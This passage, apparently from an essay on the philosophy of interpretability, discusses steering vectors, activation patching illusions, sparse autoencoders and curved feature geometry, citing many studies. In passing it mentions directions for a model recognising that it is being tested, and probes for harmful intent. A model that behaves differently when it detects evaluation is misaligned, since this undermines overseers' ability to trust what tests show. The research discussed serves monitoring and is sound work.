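Both descriptions of the weights are exact, so neither predicts better. The network looks simple in one and complicated in the other, which seems to fit van Fraassen's view. But it is a fact about the network that it looks simple in coordinates designed for multiplication, since a network with random weights would almost certainly look messy in them. The researchers also didn't find these coordinates by trying thousands of alternatives, because mathematicians had long used powers to turn multiplication into addition. If someone searches through enough coordinate systems, one may make a network look fairly simple by chance, so simplicity found that way is much weaker evidence.

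How networks develop gives another reason to trust simplicity. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on large weights. Late in training, the weights shrank and the networks relied on fewer frequencies. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks memorised their examples and didn't learn to add new pairs. Physicists know less about how the laws of nature came about, so interpretability researchers have a better reason to expect a simple mechanism than physicists have to expect simple laws.

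However, the penalty favours small weights, which are not the same as a short description or few active features. He and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, frequencies compete within each neuron of their networks until one dominates. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on the same task doesn't always lead to a single frequency, so a researcher who expects one frequency per neuron has to check the neurons. A researcher who expects a model's features to be sparse also has to check, because an SAE's penalty on active directions comes from training the SAE, not from training the model.

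Simple rules also tend to predict new cases better than complicated ones that fit the old cases equally well, because a complicated rule can more easily fit chance features of the old cases. This is a good reason to prefer simple descriptions, but an instrumentalist can accept it too. It doesn't help us choose between two descriptions that make the same predictions in every case, such as the two for cubes and eggs.

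In that example, simplicity doesn't even single out one description. "Colour" and "shape" are simpler labels in English, but the half-sum and half-difference need fewer active numbers. The rest of the network may give us a reason to choose between them. If one group of earlier neurons responds only to colour and another only to shape, the colour and shape description remains simple when we extend it to those neurons, while the half-sum and half-difference each depend on both groups.

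## Does successful intervention show that a direction is real?

When several descriptions fit the same observations, researchers can intervene on the network and observe the effect. Many interpretability researchers regard a successful intervention as better evidence for a direction than a successful probe. A probe can find information that the network never uses, whereas moving activations along a direction changes the output only if later layers respond to the change.

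### Hacking's electrons

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking gave the classic argument for trusting interventions. A physicist had told him about an experiment to look for fractions of the electron's charge on a small niobium ball. To change the ball's charge, the experimenters sprayed it with electrons or positrons, their positively charged counterparts. Hacking commented that "if you can spray them then they are real".

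Hacking was thinking of experiments that use electrons as tools to find out about other things, rather than experiments that test whether electrons exist. At Stanford, for example, physicists built a gun that fired electrons spinning mostly one way, to find out whether one of the forces of nature distinguishes left from right. They relied on a few causal properties of electrons, and the gun worked. Hacking thought this entitles us to believe in electrons without believing any complete theory of them. Theories of the electron have changed several times, and people who work on the same experiment may hold different ones.

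The standard objection is that people can manipulate something successfully while misdescribing it. For centuries people drained marshes to prevent malaria, which they blamed on bad air. Drainage often worked because it removed the standing water in which mosquitoes breed. Hacking could reply that they manipulated water, which is real, and never manipulated bad air separately. This seems right, but then a successful intervention supports belief only in whatever we manipulated, and we still have to find out what that was.

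A steering vector is a list of numbers, and a researcher can add any list of numbers to an activation. The vector's existence is therefore not in doubt the way the electron's once was. Calling the direction real means claiming that it represents a particular concept and that the model uses it when nobody is intervening. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment fits Hacking's pattern better than most steering does, because the researchers used directions for test recognition to study something else, the model's behavior.

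### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns the three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow (information, use and misrepresentation) into experiments. Many philosophers of cognitive science accept some version of these conditions.

A probe that works on new inputs shows that the activation contains the information. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher reduces the information, leaves the rest of the activation as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the researcher removes the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50 percent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, the intervention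 has changed the output, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

The test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake by the model. Suppose a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word, and this explains the mistake.

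Steering comes closest to this last test, except that the researcher usually pushes the activation towards a value of her choice, whether or not it is the true one. Probing and steering therefore cover different parts of the claim:

| Condition | What a probe shows | What steering shows |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information | The information is there, if the probe works on new inputs | Nothing directly |
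| Used by the system | Nothing directly | Later layers can respond to the direction, but perhaps do not rely on it normally |
| Can misrepresent | The readout is sometimes wrong | A false readout can produce the matching false output |

Removing a direction is a better test of whether a model normally relies on it than adding more of it. Harding warns that even removal can mislead, because backup mechanisms may take over and leave the output almost unchanged even though the model was using the information.

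### How often steering works

The best-known successful intervention used Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge direction from 2024. The direction was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held the direction at ten times its highest normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A direction unrelated to the bridge would be very unlikely to have this effect. But the demonstration alone doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco.

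One striking case is also weak evidence of how often steering works. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in the 2023 model Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behaviour or attitude. For each of 250 questions in a set, Braun recorded the model's activation with the answer that fits the behaviour and subtracted its activation with the other answer. Braun averaged these differences to get the steering vector, added it to the activations on 500 new questions, and measured how much the model's preference for the fitting answer rose.

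The model's preference did rise on average, but it fell on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3 percent in one set to 50 percent in another. A weaker preference does not always change the model's answer. Still, a vector that weakens the preference on half the questions in a set gives no useful prediction about any one of them.

One of two geometric properties of the activations that predicted where steering would be unreliable is how well the individual differences agree in direction with their average, which is the steering vector. Differences that point in many directions partly cancel, so their average is short. In the sets that were easiest to steer, a single difference was typically about twice as long as the average, and in the hardest sets it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a set were equally long, these ratios would correspond to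 typical angles of about 60 and 76 degrees between a single difference and the steering vector. Even in the easiest sets, the vector is therefore a rough summary of the individual differences.

The other property is how far apart the activations for the two answers are along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. Where the groups overlapped, adding a fixed amount of the vector often failed.

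Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Successful steering would then be evidence that the representation is linear, and failure would be evidence against it. But low agreement between examples can also occur without curvature. A set of questions about "honesty" might draw on several straight directions, some about politeness and others about facts, and their average would be just as short as if the representation were curved.

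Braun also trained linear classifiers on the activations. In a set that was hard to steer, one classifier gave a direction along which the activations for the two answers did not overlap. This is weak evidence that the activations contain information steering cannot reach, because Braun trained the classifier on 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and measured the separation on the same 1,000. When there are more entries than activations, some weighted sum of the entries will perfectly separate almost any labels, including random ones.

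Braun compared seven formats for the training prompts, some with added instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour differed in direction by as much as 86 degrees, which is almost perpendicular. Yet no format clearly did best, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one was usually easy to steer with the others. This is the most awkward result for a realist because, if success shows that a direction is real, a behaviour seems to have several real directions. Part of the explanation may be that with some formats the activation is recorded before the model answers, and with others after, when the model is preparing a different word. The vectors' effects also agreed much less on individual questions than on average, and some vectors tended to help where others did harm, so a closer test could tell them apart.

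### Clear labels and useful directions

One might expect a direction that is a real unit of the model's computation to be both easy to interpret and effective for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* using 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three language models. Each set of 30 covered five types of SAE at six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 directions active at a time.

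The interpretability score again measured how well a language model could tell from a short description when a direction was active. To score steering, the researchers added the direction while the model was answering a request. Another language model then rated whether the answer contained the concept, still followed the instructions and was fluent. The final score combined the three ratings so that frequent mentions of the concept couldn't make up for incoherent text.

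The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30 (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that, leaving ties aside, the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs (0.54). It was slightly negative among those with about 520 active directions, but there were too few of these SAEs to distinguish this from no correlation.

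Wang and colleagues then selected the directions that, when amplified, most changed the model's next-word probabilities. Their steering scores were on average 52.52 percent higher than those of directions chosen by the best earlier method. Among the selected directions, the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero.

The interpretability score measures which texts activate a direction, while the steering score measures how steering with it changes the output. A direction could track a concept perfectly at a layer after which the model makes little use of it. Another could strongly affect the output but activate on a mix of unrelated texts. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a direction, and effective steering is poor evidence that the label is right. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.30, because both scores rely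 on language models as judges and on a sample of each SAE's directions, and noise in either score weakens the measured correlation.

### The right effect by an unusual route

Even an intervention with exactly the expected effect can mislead. Instead of adding a fixed vector, researchers often copy part of an activation from one run of the model into another, which they call patching. For example, they run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store an activation, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the activation they moved matters for the answer. To test a single direction, they change only the readout along it:

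patched activation = old activation + (new readout − old readout) × direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong, using a tiny network that copies a number. It computes three inner numbers from an input *x*: h1 = *x*, h2 = 0 and h3 = *x*. Its output is 2 × h2 + h3. So h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. h2 could affect the output but is always 0, so the output is just h3.

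Now take the direction that points equally towards h1 and h2. Suppose the network is processing the input 1, and we patch in the readout from a run on the input 5. The sum of h1 and h2 has to rise from 1 to 5, and the patch divides this increase of 4 equally between them:

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output (2 × h2 + h3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
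| Input 1, with h1 and h2 both copied from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The patched network outputs 5, just as if it had received 5. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from h1, which the output ignores, and put half of it into h2, which the network does not otherwise use. The patch left h3 at its old value of 1. A researcher who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along this direction. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h1 disconnected and one like h2 dormant.

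Removing the direction doesn't reveal the problem. For the input 1, removing it leaves the values 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the output falls to 0, as if the network had lost its only record of the input. But when we copy h1 and h2 as a whole (last row of the table), the output stays at 1, so this part of the network carries nothing that the output depends on.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 when it completed sentences about Mary and John. One direction in the middle of a layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They had searched for a direction with the desired effect, and such a search can itself produce the effect, much as an unrestricted mapping can do the computing that its user attributes to the network. The next step ignores many of the directions in such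 a layer, so a search has many disconnected directions to combine with dormant ones.

Researchers can change a fact that a model outputs by adjusting the weights of one layer, even a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues think this may happen because the edit opens a dormant pathway. They did not reject patching altogether, since they also found a direction for the order of the names that passed further checks, this time in the running total to which the layers add their outputs.

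### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". In their view, these cases are discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. The copying network can also be described in other coordinates. Let *a* be h1 + h2 and *b* be h2 − h1. Then 2 × h2 equals *a* + *b*, and on a normal run:

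output = *a* + *b* + h3 = *x* − *x* + *x*

On this description, the network copies its input in two ways and cancels one of the copies. The patch changes *a* from 1 to 5 but leaves *b* at −1, so *a* and *b* no longer cancel, and the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

This is the ambiguity between coordinate systems again, and both descriptions are exact. But anyone can write a number that is always 0 as *x* − *x*, so the description with cancelling copies fits every dormant pathway. Its fit is therefore no evidence that the network computes this way. Makelov and colleagues had already considered this possibility and thought it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel perfectly.

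Wu and colleagues also criticise the test meant to expose an illusion, which compares patching the full direction with patching only the part that the next step can read. They apply it to h3, which both sides regard as the right place to look. Patching the readable part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h3. However, the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and they leave the readable part at its original length of about 0.45, which weakens the patch. Rescaling the readable part to length 1 makes the inner numbers 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection, but here it removes the objection. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so it can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network with only one output.

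Their criticism of the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. The model completes the sentences correctly 91.6 percent of the time, but patching the suspicious directions made it switch to the intended name in at most 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues mainly measured how much the gap between the two names' scores shrank, which can happen without any change in the answer. Wu and colleagues regard 4 percent as a failure to find anything relevant, and compare it with about 85 percent in their own work on another model. A perfect effect can be misleading, as the copying network shows, but the GPT-2 figures aren't evidence that this happens in language models.

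The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* That version's abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to patching, which does not rule out careful ones.

### What an intervention has to show

A careful intervention should change only the property it targets. This is difficult because the same activation carries information about many properties, so a push meant for one can disturb others. Harding imagines a model that has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher removes the information about singular and plural, and "waves" and "wave" become equally likely, as she predicted. But the intervention may also have scrambled the model's analysis of the sentence, which would have had the same effect. To check,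 she can train probes for other properties and see whether their readouts stay roughly the same. She can't test every property, but she can test the ones that rival explanations rely on. She can also test sentences in which singular and plural make no difference, since the intervention should not make the output worse there.

She also needs to compare the effect with that of random directions at the same strength, as Anthropic did with random SAE directions in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. The value of this comparison depends on the kind of random directions used. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting points edited facts as well as fully trained SAEs did. An effect larger than that of arbitrary noise may therefore not show that training found the right direction.

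If a direction represents how strongly a concept is present, pushing harder along it should have a larger effect, at least up to a point, and pushing the other way should have the opposite effect. Pharmacologists call this a dose-response relation, and studies of steering often don't report one. Most of Braun's main experiments used a single strength, according to a shorter paper that also reports them, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Wang and colleagues tried six strengths for each direction but kept only the best one for the final score. That is a sensible way to measure how useful a direction can be, but the final score doesn't show whether the effect grows steadily or appears at only one setting.

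A smooth dose-response relation doesn't rule out a dormant pathway. In the copying network, half the patch moves the output halfway, from 1 to 3, although the whole effect goes through h2. To detect the dormant pathway, a researcher has to compare the patched activation with those from normal runs, where h2 is always 0. Harding similarly worries that pushing activations far from their usual values can cause strange behaviour that gets worse with each later layer. The same worry applies to the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, which used an activation ten times the normal maximum.

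Checking each number separately isn't enough, but a new combination doesn't always invalidate an intervention. Copying only h3 from the input 5 gives 1, 0 and 5. No input produces this combination, because h1 and h3 are always equal, but every number is within its usual range and the effect goes through the pathway that the network normally uses. The cleanest intervention adds the whole difference between the two activations, which is 4, 0 and 4. This gives exactly the activation for the input 5, with h2 still at 0. Steering vectors made from differences between activations are similar, so they are less likely to activate a dormant pathway than directions found by searching for an effect. But a steering vector is an average over many differences, and a researcher usually adds it to activations from other prompts, at a strength she has chosen. She still has to check whether the result resembles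 activations that the model produces without intervention.

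## Where the straight-line description goes wrong

A surveyor who treats the ground as flat makes an error of less than a millimetre over 100 metres. Over ten kilometres, the error grows to almost eight metres, always in the same direction. She can safely use the approximation on a building plot because the error is tiny and she knows at what distance it starts to matter. For feature directions, we can likewise ask how large the errors are, whether they follow a pattern, and whether anyone knows in advance where they will occur.

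### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. If Monday sits at the end of the first axis, the days have these coordinates:

| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
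| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first axis alone gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, and it also fails to separate two other pairs of days. It captures half of the variance, and no other single direction captures more, because the seven points are equally spread out in every direction. Using both axes distinguishes all seven days.

Turning the axis by about 13 degrees gives every day its own value, but the order becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Monday and Tuesday are then only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 on the circle, so a little noise would be enough to confuse them.

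Straight directions work much better for detecting a single day. Monday is the only day with a value above 0.8 on the first axis, and each of the other days has a direction along which it alone is above 0.8. A researcher who tested seven probes, one per day, would find that they all worked perfectly.

She would have more trouble with steering. The arrow from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). If she adds it to Friday, she gets (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday. The "one day later" vector has moved Friday a day back. Averaging the arrows for all seven days, as researchers often do to make a steering vector, doesn't help. The seven arrows lead around the circle and back to the start, so their average is zero.

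### Circles, onions and curves

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found circles like this by grouping similar SAE directions in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To exclude ordinary features that merely happen to be plotted together, such as latitude and longitude, they called a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Real data seldom meet this definition exactly, so they scored how close each group came. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekday group ranked 9th, the group for years of the twentieth century 15th and the month group 28th. They found few other groups that they could interpret, and did not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

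They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle and replacing everything else in it with an average had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

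Two weighted sums are enough to read a circle, because it fits in a flat plane. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that weighted sums cannot read at all. They trained small recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sequence one item at a time, to memorise up to nine symbols and repeat them. The smallest networks stored the symbols at different sizes instead of in different directions.

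Decimal numbers work in a similar way. If we store the digits 3, 7 and 2 as 3.72, we can recover the 7 only after removing the 3, and no multiple of 3.72 gives the second digit in general. Csordás and colleagues compare such codes to the layers of an onion. To test the idea, they tried to replace one stored symbol with another and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence:

| Numbers in the network's state | Success if each position has its own directions | Success if each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own directions | Success if each position has its own size |
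|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks are the clearest counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. But they had to store up to nine symbols in 48 or 64 numbers, and larger networks did use separate directions. The result shows that training can produce an onion code, but not that large language models contain any.

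A more recent paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues 2026, first published in October 2025), examines how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives word fragments, not letters, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the line and whether the next word will fit.

A linear probe accounts for 98.5 percent of the variance in the character count, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 or 5 characters on lines of up to 150 characters. A set of 150 separate probes, one for each possible count, had a typical error of 5, so one straight direction predicts the count about as well. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count, the 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and capturing 95 percent of their variance took six dimensions. Replacing the activation's position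 in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

The straight-line description is accurate here about what the activation contains, but it would mislead someone about how the model uses it. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current count with the line's width. This is done by an attention head, a part of the network that multiplies numbers from two positions in the text and adds up the products. If each quantity were a single number, a count of 40 on a line of width 42 would give 1,680, and the same count on a line of width 100 would give 4,000, so the emptier line would score higher. With curves, the head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a width a few characters larger, which makes the score highest just before the line runs out. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. They also note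 that 150 counts on a straight line would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts.

### When does a repair save the hypothesis?

Lee and colleagues list the circles and the onion code as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, along with spirals that other researchers have found for numbers and for the periodic table. Whether a circle belongs on this list depends on what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues say that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. Chris Olah's 2024 distinction between one-dimensional features and features that add and scale leads to the same conclusion. On his reading, the formula survives if we let each feature have several dimensions:

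activation = sum of (feature's position in its own small subspace) + constant + error

Allowing features to have a small number of dimensions is harmless only if "small" has a limit. Without one, we can treat the whole activation as a single feature with 4,096 dimensions, and the formula fits every network exactly. Engels and colleagues speak of "low-dimensional" features without fixing a number, though their definition of irreducibility at least rules out merging unrelated features. The onion code is harder to accommodate. It can also be written as a sum of vectors, but the size of a vector represents the symbol's position, whereas in the original formula it represents the feature's strength. Counting the onion code as an instance of the formula therefore means giving up the claim that a feature's vector grows or shrinks with its strength.

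Revising the hypothesis saves it if the new version rules out something researchers could then have observed. Redescribing the Othello board as "mine" and "yours" passed this test because intervening on the new directions could have failed to produce the predicted effect. The curve for character counts also passed because it led to a specific account of what the attention heads do. Adding dimensions until the fit is good, without predicting anything new, only protects the hypothesis from refutation.

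Another defence keeps the features one-dimensional and explains the circle as a by-product. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained a small network to compress lists of the words in a passage, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, into about 1,000 numbers each. Each word is a one-dimensional feature by construction, since it is either in the passage or not. Yet the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and when space is short, the network can save some by giving similar directions to words that often appear together. The resulting interference can help the network reconstruct the list, as when "December" in a passage helps it recover "Christmas". A plain weighted sum still recovered the month words with an R² of 0.98.

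The paper contrasts this with networks that need a numerical value for a calculation. One such network learned to give the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so no two cities appeared together more often than any others, but the network's activations still formed a map. Keeping only the activation directions for the cities' coordinates reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22 percent. So a map or circle can come from words that often appear together or from a quantity that the network uses in a calculation, and a plot of the activations may look much the same in both cases.

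For weekdays, these explanations make different predictions about the gaps between the days. If the circle represents time as a continuous quantity, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time between them, perhaps Monday evening. If it is seven separate features packed into a small space, the gaps need not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for continuity, because phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards Tuesday.

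Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same shifts, but clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway towards the next day. This changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving the activation equally far in a direction they had derived from prompts about early and late times changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day in a direction almost at right angles to the circle.

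When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Earlier researchers had seen smooth changes, but they had intervened close to the output, where shifting the activation changes word probabilities almost directly. Part of the step pattern arises because the weekday names are among the possible next words, though a weaker pattern remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded them.

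Prompts that left the day uncertain did not fill the gaps between days either. If a prompt leaves open whether a flight is on Monday or Tuesday, and the network represents each day at half strength, the sum should lie midway between the two. Instead, the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the days and moved 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre. A defender of one-dimensional features can say that the network represented only one day, but more weakly. The original formula allows this because it does not limit how strengths depend on the text. But it would also have allowed the midpoint, so the result is little evidence for it.

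These findings favour seven separate states over a continuous ring, but only for weekdays, which are discrete to begin with. Gupta and colleagues suggest trying the same tests on something that varies continuously, such as colour. Their results don't contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who moved activations from one day to another. Those interventions show that the plane encodes the day, but not that the model adds days by turning around the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model had a circular arrangement but didn't calculate with it.

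Revising the hypothesis to cover the circle of days of the week does not fix a tool built on the original version. Steering with a single "one day later" vector will still move Friday in the wrong direction, whether we call the circle a two-dimensional linear feature or seven one-dimensional ones.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Curved features are one possible source of reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether the error of SAEs on three language models could be predicted, which would be impossible if it were random noise. They fitted weighted sums of each activation on 150,000 examples and tested them on another 97,000. For most SAEs, the weighted sums predicted between 70 and 95 percent of the variation in the size of the error. They predicted the error itself less well, with an R² between 0.15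 and 0.72, but these results still show that the error is not purely random. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same words as small ones.

A predictable error can support the feature picture, because it may come from features that the SAE has not yet learned, such as the coffee shops in Olah's example. A weighted sum of the activation can detect such features. Consistent with this, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew.

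The part of the error that weighted sums could not predict, however, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as the number of active directions stayed the same. In other layers it fell slightly. Allowing more active directions reduced it, but made the description less sparse. Engels and colleagues also searched for better strengths for the existing directions, in case the SAE had chosen those strengths badly. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

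They conclude that this remainder probably isn't made of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture. Their more direct evidence is modest. They trained one new SAE on the predictable part of the error, which left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, and another on the rest, which left 59 percent. The directions from the unpredictable part were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. If one part consisted of features and the other did not, we might expect a larger difference. The constancy across dictionary sizes is stronger evidence, but we can only guess whether it continues for dictionaries much larger than those they tested.

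It also matters whether the rest of the network uses what the SAE leaves out. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and found that this harmed the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did, which suggested that the network does use what is left out. But Engels and colleagues report that the difference disappeared in follow-up work with a fairer comparison, in which the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. SAE errors therefore do as much damage as pushing the activation part of the way towards that of an unrelated text. Engels and colleagues also found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error each contributed to the harm roughly in proportion to their size.

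The usual way of reporting this harm makes it look small. A language model's loss measures how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and researchers often report the share of the loss that an SAE "recovers":

share recovered = (loss without the layer's activation − loss with the SAE) ÷ (loss without the layer's activation − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2, and the loss after setting the activation to zero is 12. The SAE then recovers 98 percent of the loss that zeroing adds. But a model with one of its layers zeroed out is close to useless, so almost any replacement scores well against it. If replacing the activation with its average gives a loss of 4, the same SAE recovers only 90 percent against that baseline. In both cases the SAE raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, which means the model gives the correct next word about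 18 percent less probability on average.

An average can also hide large errors on a few words. The same rise of 0.2 could come from a rise of 4 on one word in twenty and none on the others. On those words, the probability of the correct answer would fall to less than a fiftieth of what it was. Since SAEs of different sizes tend to fail on the same words, someone who relies on one should check the errors on the texts she cares about, not only the average over ordinary web pages.

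### Beyond the fitted conditions

If SAE directions are the units in which a model represents things, they should be especially useful on unfamiliar data. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activation, including one that reflects some quirk of the training examples. A probe limited to a few directions from the SAE's dictionary is less able to fit such quirks. In Musgrave's terms, the hope was that a claim about SAE directions would have a wider domain than a claim about a fitted probe.

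In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of this idea. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them partly on data from sources unlike the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A probe that used a single SAE direction could not fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 SAE directions fitted them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

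The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and these too did worse on unfamiliar data. So the SAE had lost information relevant to harmful intent, and the loss was hard to notice on familiar data.

This counts against the dictionary more than against straight directions, since the ordinary probe that beat it also uses a straight direction. But the ordinary probe won't necessarily succeed on other concepts. The factuality probe that failed on "opposite day" was also an ordinary linear probe, and tests on familiar data hadn't revealed the problem there either.

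### A condition that researchers can check

To know when the straight-line description is likely to be wrong, researchers need to find out what makes a concept more or less likely to have a linear form. The best-supported answer so far comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which links linear form to how often the relevant words appeared together in the training data.

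Merullo and colleagues studied 25 factual relations. For "Miles Davis plays the", a language model starts from an activation for the musician and, many layers later, reaches one from which it predicts "trumpet". For each relation, they approximated all these steps with a single formula, weights × activation + constant, which they estimated from eight examples. They tested the formula by using it to calculate edits to the musician's activation meant to make the model name a different instrument. They counted a relation as nearly perfectly linear if these edits worked more than 90 percent of the time. The formula is more general than a single direction, because its weights form a table, but it is linear in the same sense.

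The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two members of a relation appeared together in the training text. The correlations with the frequency of either member alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Above a certain average number of joint appearances, relations were consistently close to linear:

| Model | Joint appearances needed, on average |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
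| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

For the OLMo models, Merullo and colleagues checked versions saved at eight stages of training, from 41 billion word fragments to 2 trillion. The threshold count was about the same at whatever stage of training a relation reached it. An early version of the model already had a linear form for relations that were common enough, although it was much less capable. Some relations below the threshold were also linear, so a low count doesn't rule out a linear form.

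The result gives a researcher something to check before she relies on a linear description, which most approximations in this field don't offer. But three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size, and all 25 relations were factual. Relations also tended to be more linear when the model recalled the facts more accurately. If a model has never learned who runs a small company, it may have no representation of that fact, and a failed linear test would then not be evidence of a nonlinear one.

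Counting joint appearances also requires access to the training data, which most companies do not publish. Merullo and colleagues showed that one can partly work backwards and estimate the counts from how linear a model's relations are. This can help someone learn what a model was trained on, but not whether a relation is linear, because the estimate requires measuring linearity first.

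## How much truth does each use require?

Researchers who know where a linear description tends to fail still have to decide how much error to accept, which depends on how they will use it. An engineer who follows a false lead loses an afternoon, but a company that wrongly concludes its model never deceives anyone may release a dangerous product. Realists and instrumentalists could each be right about some of these uses.

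### The cost of being wrong

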